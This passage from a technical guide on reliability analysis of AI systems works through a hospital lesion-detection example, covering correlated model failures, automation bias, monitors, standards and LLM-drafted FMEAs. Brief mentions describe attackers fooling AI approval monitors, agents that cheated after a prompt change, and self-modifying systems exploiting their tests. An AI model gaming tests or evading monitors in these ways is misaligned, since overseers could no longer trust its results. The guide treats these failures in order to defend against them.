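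Limiting the harm comes last because the system still fails. But it's the only defence that doesn't require anyone to know the cause, so it's worth keeping even when the others look strong. Sometimes it also makes the failure less likely. For example, the National Academies describe a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. Slowing down as it approaches would reduce the damage from a collision and give the camera a better view of the object.

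### Which differences help

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, call diversity the primary means of dealing with common cause failures in nuclear control systems. They add that it makes a system more complex and may not address every source of systematic failure. For learned models, the evidence depends on what differs:

| What differs | What is known about the effect | What can still be shared |
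|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Errors are more correlated within one provider, but models from different companies still agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts | Public data, base model |
| Model family | In one programming test, votes among three programs gave 44% of the gain expected from independence with at least two models, and 27% with one | Hard inputs, specification |
| Training data | Little direct evidence, but it should help if the cause is a gap in the data or a labelling habit | Cases that are rare everywhere |
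| Method | In theory, joint failures can be rarer than under independence, but few pairs of methods have such different weaknesses | Sensor, specification |
| Sensor or other source of information | Little direct evidence, but a strong argument from how failures arise | Staff, and cases that are hard for both sensors |

These results come from different tasks, so they don't establish a firm ranking. Still, using a different source of information seems the best choice when that is practical, because no model can find a lesion that its image doesn't show. In a test of language-model monitors, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found that sharing an information source predicted which pairs of monitors an attacker would fool together, while sharing a model family did not.

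A second sensor can be valuable even if it isn't very good. Suppose an ultrasound examination finds only half of all lesions, but does so independently of the scanner, the models and the physician's reading of the scan. It would halve the total number of missed lesions, from 717 to about 358. The third model misses only 5% of lesions but leaves the total at 681, which an independent test could match by finding one lesion in twenty. Ultrasound would help less if small lesions were hard to find with either method, so the hospital would have to test the combination.

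Conventional plausibility checks have a similar advantage. A short program could compare today's list with the patient's last report and warn the physician if a known lesion has disappeared. The program has no training data, so it can't have learned the models' blind spots, and an engineer can read the whole rule. It helps only patients who have an earlier report, and only if that report didn't depend on the same models.

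### Human review as a component

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, can lead the physician to approve an incorrect suggestion that the check was meant to catch.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

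| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong on their own.

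Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action*. They had 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked at fewer points per second in these images when they used the AI.

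This is close to the hospital's situation, in which an empty list reassures the physician. But automation bias may not explain the whole drop in sensitivity. When the AI marked healthy tissue, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they recalled fewer of those patients than before. If they had followed the AI, they would have recalled more. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have lowered their sensitivity. The small test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

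Experience may protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both without AI and with the false mark. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing. One possible reason is that experts can check a specific mark, but have no such starting point when the AI misses something.

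Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of assessments. This figure isn't comparable with Taib's 61%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a reason for the hospital's manager not to shorten the reading time for scans with an empty list.

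In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI helped pathologists far more often than it misled them. Across 5,264 assisted readings, they corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and changed 12 correct ones to match a wrong AI output. In another 81 readings, their diagnosis matched the AI's wrong output, but they had also been wrong without it. These 81 matter as much in a fault tree as automation bias does, because the pathologist and the model failed on the same case. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where a further review can correct an AI error only if the human readers don't share it.

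People don't always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Arrangements that keep review independent

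Having physicians read the scan before they see the software's result may achieve little if they can then change their reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading the mammogram, and revised their reading towards it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

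Both rates fell by roughly half with heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. However, the session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Heatmaps also come from the same model as the advice, and they may be of little use when the model has found nothing.

The hospital should therefore have physicians record their findings before the software's list appears. They could add findings afterwards, but deleting one would require a second physician who hasn't seen the list. The software could then help find lesions without leading physicians to drop correct findings. This would mean more false alarms and more work for the second physician.

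*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study of 461,818 women that used a similar arrangement alongside a riskier one. The AI alerted radiologists to a mammogram it had classified as suspicious only after they had judged it normal. The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

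The riskier arrangement was a tag that told radiologists in advance that the AI considered an examination normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (1.3 per 10,000). In the control group, where radiologists didn't see the AI's judgement, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal (2.3 per 10,000). Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. The AI group's overall cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher, so any loss from the tag was smaller than the gain from the whole system.

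Another option is to use the AI only after people have finished. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, the AI was an extra reader after the normal process and flagged cases for another look. This added 4% to 6% to the reading workload and found additional cancers, of which 83% were invasive and 47% measured 10 millimetres or less.

Reviewers can also use information that the model doesn't have. *Navigating the Spectrum* points out that most AI tools for chest X-rays use only the frontal image. Radiologists can also consult the side view. At the hospital, the physician could also use the patient's symptoms and earlier scans.

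An analyst can treat the physician as an independent barrier against the models' errors if the physician reads the original scan, commits to a finding before seeing the list, and has the same time for every scan. Even then, the scanner and lesions that are hard for anyone to detect remain shared causes. The physician's miss rate in the tree should come from cases that both models missed.

### Monitors and abstention

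A monitor that flags unfamiliar scans can have the same blind spots as the model, particularly if developers trained both on the same data. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If model A learned to recognise lesions by their brightness, a monitor that uses A's internal features may ignore texture. The monitor would then fail to flag a new kind of lesion that differs only in texture, even though A can't recognise it.

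Different kinds of monitor can partly compensate for each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three on a vision system for landing aircraft. The first checked the operating conditions, the second whether the image resembled the training data, and the third whether the model could handle the image. The safety gain from using all three was nearly the sum of their separate gains. But monitors tied to the model were more sensitive to disturbances that affected the model, so the paper recommends removing clearly unfamiliar images before running those monitors. Each added monitor also rejected more images, including some that the model could have handled.

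*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) reduces the dependence between a detector and its monitor by comparing the detector's features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. It treats a mismatch as a sign that the detector may have missed a person. The comparison would be less useful at a hospital whose detector was built on the same general-purpose model.

With abstention, the model gives no answer when it is uncertain. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a system that decided only the 38% of examinations it was certain about and left the rest to radiologists. It detected almost as many cancers as two radiologists did, 6.6 per 1,000 examinations compared with 6.7. But abstention can't catch a cancer that the model misses when it is certain. The AI's sensitivity on the examinations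 it was certain about was 85.4%, so it missed about one in seven of the cancers among them.

The hospital can test a monitor or an abstention rule on the 17 lesions that both models missed. A monitor that flags 10% of all scans would flag about two of the 17 by chance. If it flags only two, it adds no useful protection against joint misses, however well it detects upside-down images.

### Two defences at the hospital

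Suppose the hospital puts an image quality check before both models and has physicians read each scan before the list appears. The new estimate depends on these assumptions:

- The check is a conventional program that looks for streaks. It catches 90% of the artefacts that hide a lesion.
- The technician repeats a flagged scan on a different scanner, and the new image is readable. A repeat on the same scanner could have the same streak, because the detector would still be dirty.
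- Reading first lowers the physicians' miss rate for lesions that the software missed from 30% to 10%, and nobody deletes a correct finding after seeing the list.

The check reduces the artefact's probability from 0.002 to 0.0002. The probability that the software misses a lesion in a readable image is still 0.017225, so with both defences the total is

0.0002 + 0.017225 × 0.1 = 0.00192,

or 192 missed lesions per 100,000. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation with the miss rates from Taib's study, 61% with the AI's output and 29% without it.

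| Defences | Physicians miss 30%, or 10% if they read first | Physicians miss 61%, or 29% if they read first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 717 | 1,251 |
| Quality check | 537 | 1,071 |
| Reading first | 372 | 700 |
| Both | 192 | 520 |

If the hospital tolerates 500 missed lesions, reading first is enough under the more favourable assumptions, but under the others even both defences together fall slightly short. Taib's rates come from a small test with a different kind of scan, so the hospital shouldn't adopt them, but they are a reason to check the 10% figure by measurement.

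The estimate also depends on how staff use the defences. If technicians repeat scans on the same scanner and half still have the streak, the total rises from 192 to 282. If physicians instead withdraw one in five correct findings after seeing an empty list, their miss rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the total rises to 502, which cancels most of the benefit of reading first.

The fault tree doesn't include the unnecessary repeat scans that the quality check would cause. Suppose 5% of patients have a lesion and the check wrongly flags 2% of good scans. For every 100,000 patients, the check would prevent 9 missed lesions and cause about 2,000 unnecessary repeats. If the scanner uses X-rays, each repeat exposes the patient to more radiation. A technician could look at flagged images before repeating the scan, but might dismiss some real streaks.

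With both defences in place and working as assumed, joint misses by the models account for 162 of the remaining 192 missed lesions. Improving the labels with the repair described earlier would prevent two thirds of the shared misses and reduce the total to 92, while a perfect quality check would reduce it only to 172.

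## Reviewing the analysis and keeping it current

Before the hospital relies on its estimate of 192 missed lesions per 100,000, someone who didn't produce the estimate has to accept or reject it. This reviewer may have only an afternoon to judge weeks of work. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, warn that companies often treat an FMEA as a compliance exercise. A worksheet written for compliance can be useless even if every cell is filled in.

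### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of a poor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A definition with the type of error, the input conditions and the tolerable rate | "AI error" as the top event |
| What lies outside the boundary? | A list of assumptions about neighbouring parts, with the name of the person who confirmed each | A boundary around the model alone |
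| How does each model fail? | Miss rates for different kinds of input | One box with an average accuracy |
| Where do the scores come from? | A test report, a log or a named person's judgement | Numbers with no source |
| How often does each control fail? | Tests on the failures it should catch | Every control rated effective |
| What do the redundant parts share? | A dependency table, including the unknowns | No shared causes |
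| Are the events under each AND gate independent? | A joint error test with an interval | Multiplied probabilities and no test |
| What did the team dismiss or leave without a number? | A list with reasons | No such list |
| When does the analysis expire? | Version numbers and a list of changes that reopen it | No versions and no date |

It makes sense to start with the AND gates, because a mistake there can change the result a hundredfold. A reviewer can work out the worst case without new data. The hospital first estimated 55 missed lesions per 100,000. If the models always failed together, the software would miss a lesion with a probability of 0.002 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.053. If the physician also overlooked every lesion that the software missed, the total would be 5,300 per 100,000. The real figure will be far lower, but the gap between 55 and 5,300 depends entirely on claims of independence,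 so the reviewer should ask for the test behind each claim.

A control with no recorded failures may never have been properly tested. The reviewer can pick the controls that affect the total most and ask when each last missed something. For the hospital's image quality check, a good answer would include how many scans the program flagged from a set of old scans with known streaks.

Reviewers can spot-check probabilities in the same way. At the hospital, they would soon find the assumption that physicians who read first overlook 10% of what the software missed, which nobody has measured. With the rates from Taib's small study, the total was 520, above the hospital's limit of 500. One number is not enough reason to reject the whole analysis, but approval should wait until the hospital has measured it.

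Pan and colleagues recommend writing a short reliability case before giving a system more autonomy, with headings for the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, metrics, test data, monitoring, and the limits of the evidence. Their example, on self-driving cars in California, is only seven rows long, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for one as a cover sheet.

### What the standards require

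In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company has to meet a requirement only if it claims conformity or if a law or contract obliges it to conform.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) has sections on process FMEA for offline training, redundancy and diversity, and incident feedback. But it is a technical report, so it offers guidance and no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a team's claim to "comply with TR 5469".

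ISO and IEC are preparing a firmer successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). A team can already use the drafts as a checklist but should record which draft it used, since the wording may change.

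For road vehicles, ISO (2024) published PAS 8800, a publicly available specification that contains requirements for conformity and builds on the car safety standard ISO 26262. ISO has also begun a full International Standard under the same number. Its first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, is at an early stage and will define the terms.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard's items range from mandatory to recommended, so the reviewer should ask how the team handled the mandatory ones. The third edition dates from 2023, so the reviewer should check for a later one.

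Aviation's ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026. In the draft presented there, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed. Teams must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, which grades the consequences of losing each function. They can't use ED-324/ARP6983 if the result calls for development assurance level A or B, the levels for the most dangerous failures.

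The draft also excludes human factors and information security, which EUROCAE is covering in separate reports. An analyst who followed it for a system like the hospital's would get no help in assessing physicians' trust in an empty list, which is the least certain part of the estimate.

### What makes an analysis expire

Test results apply to the system the team tested. Pan and colleagues say a team should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. The table shows where to start.

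| Change | Example | Parts to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor retrains model A | A's miss rates and threshold, and the joint error test with B |
| New data source | Training scans arrive from a second clinic | Development rows, the data and label rows of the dependency table, then everything for a new model version |
| Changed prompt or tool | The maintenance agent gains a restart command | Rows for the loop, interfaces and permissions, and tests of whole tasks |
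| Changed population | The hospital takes referrals from a cancer centre | Occurrence scores and all probabilities, though usually not the structure of the tree |
| Shared supplier | B's vendor adopts A's base model | Dependency table, AND gates and joint error test |
| Changed working practice | The manager shortens the reading time | Control structure and the physicians' miss rate |

A change in the patient population can push the miss rate over the safety limit even if the software stays the same. If hard lesions rise from 10% to 30% of cases, the joint miss rate rises to 0.0505, as calculated earlier. With both defences in place, the total miss rate is then 0.0002 + (0.0505 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 0.00535, or 535 missed lesions per 100,000 instead of 192.

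Improving one model can also make the whole system worse. Suppose B's vendor switches to A's base model, and B's miss rate falls from 5% to 4%. B now misses 40 of every 1,000 lesions. If A also misses 30 of those 40, the joint miss rate is 3% and the total rises from 192 to 330. A reviewer who saw only B's new test report would approve the update.

The hospital may never hear about such a switch, so its contracts should require vendors to announce changes to base models and training data. It can also run a fixed set of old scans through the system every week and compare the results, which would reveal an unannounced update. Because the test scans stay the same, this would not reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital also has to monitor the mix of incoming cases.

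Small changes to a prompt deserve the same suspicion, since one sentence in the instructions made many of Vaid's agents cheat. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update the system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and an independent test. A higher score after the update may only mean the system has learned to exploit the test.

### From an incident to a revised worksheet

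Reliability engineers call the process of recording failures and fixing their causes a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Suppose a hospital has treated patient mix-ups as negligible because it checks barcodes. An emergency patient arrives without a wristband, and a technician files the scan under another patient's name. Four months later, another doctor finds the lesion that the report should have mentioned.

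1. Staff record what happened, including the software versions and which checks they carried out.
2. The hospital contacts both patients and looks for other scans of people without wristbands.
3. The analyst looks for the failure in the worksheet and the tree. The mix-up appears only as a written assumption beside the tree.
4. The analyst adds it to both branches. At one mix-up in 10,000 scans, the total rises from 192 to about 202, because neither defence helps if the physician is reading someone else's scan.
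5. The team chooses an action, an owner and a deadline. For example, the scanner could refuse to start without a barcode.
6. The team checks whether mix-ups have become rarer and whether the action has caused new failures, such as staff keeping spare wristbands to get the scanner started.

If the worksheet already lists the failure, the incident is a reason to recheck its scores and control. If the failure isn't listed, the analyst should also ask what else the team overlooked for the same reason. In this case, other safeguards may also depend on a wristband.

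The last step needs rates rather than counts. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, the times when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox (224 versus 58), but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles versus Waymo's 0.083.

Trends can also be misleading. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly figures varied more than chance alone would explain. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. The rates at Cruise and Pony AI did fall, by about 7% and 14% a month.

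Missed lesions are often found months later, so the latest quarter will look better than it was. A team that compares it with the previous year may credit the apparent improvement to a repair that did nothing.

Incidents elsewhere can also suggest new rows. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, explored using a chatbot to extract FMEA entries from US vehicle recall records. Incident reports like these rarely include the number of uses without a failure, so they can't supply occurrence scores.

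### Drafts by language models

Other researchers have asked language models to draft the analysis itself. A reviewer would most like to know what share of the experts' failure modes a model can find. In *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) at IBM measured something close to this, but for components rather than failure modes. They gave the models the name of a machine and asked them to list the parts likely to fail.

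Without examples, the models recovered 5% to 18% of the components in the experts' FMEAs. With 15 examples from similar equipment, the best model recovered 60.5%, and combining several sets of answers raised this to 66.9%. That still leaves out a third of the components and all their failure modes. The models, such as Llama 3, are now old, and current ones may do much better. But the large benefit from examples suggests a team should give the model its own past analyses.

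*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could add to existing expert analyses of radiotherapy planning software. Of the models' 190 suggestions, 79 were new, 67 were duplicates, and 44 were vague, implausible or irrelevant. The new failure mode with the highest risk priority number (RPN) was that users skip manual checks because they assume someone or something else has done them. An earlier analysis had listed missing checks, though with a different cause, so some of the novelty is debatable. The researchers also removed any failure mode that the experts had already found, so the results don't show how many of those the models could recover.

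The models' scores were much less useful than their suggestions. Their mean RPN was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. The concordance index, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, was 0.53, and random ordering would give 0.5. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement. A team can keep the failure modes a model suggests, but it should score them itself.

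Other tests found similar weaknesses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote, and another in which only 19% to 37% of four models' HAZOP scenarios were valid. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports an accuracy of 70% to 90%, but the models did poorly with low-quality diagrams and couldn't reliably propose new detection measures. A draft in which 90% of the rows are accurate may still omit the most important failure mode.

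Models can find shared causes by searching documents, but only if someone has written those causes down. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* describes a tool that found all 95 documented dependencies among 15 modules of car software and reported no false ones. At the hospital, nobody recorded who drew the training labels, so a search wouldn't reveal whether the physicians share the models' tendency to miss faint lesions.

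A draft can also look more complete than it is. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a tool based on a language model carried out an STPA of itself. It filled in all 156 possible unsafe control actions, marked none as inapplicable and linked each to a hazard. The program's structure guarantees those links, so they are not evidence of a careful analysis. In a separate comparison, thoroughness varied more than threefold between models from five vendors. The reviewer should therefore ask which model produced a draft and whether the team tried another.

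### When the analyst shares the blind spot

Suppose the hospital uses the model behind its maintenance agent to list the agent's failure modes. The agent accepts an outdated procedure because nothing in the text shows that it has expired, and the same model may leave this failure off the list for the same reason. A model from another company is a better choice, but the two may still share errors, as the joint tests of language models showed.

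Expert review may not fill gaps in a fault tree. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose malfunctions with fault trees. Experts drew three of its trees by hand and reviewed the other 123, which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drafted. Reviewers can correct wrong branches in such drafts, but missing branches are harder to notice.

Siddique argues that a model's draft narrows what people look for. He estimates, but has not measured, that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft instead of searching for other hazards. The concern is plausible given how radiologists respond to AI suggestions. He describes two ways to reduce the problem: people and the model can work separately before a lead analyst merges the results, or people can finish their own analysis and then ask the model to find gaps. In the second arrangement, people may still drop findings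 that the model doesn't support, so the team should record a reason for every deletion.

The hospital can test a drafting model by giving it a description of the system without the worksheet, then counting how many of the team's failure modes and past incidents it lists. Unpublished incidents are best, because published ones may have been in the model's training data.
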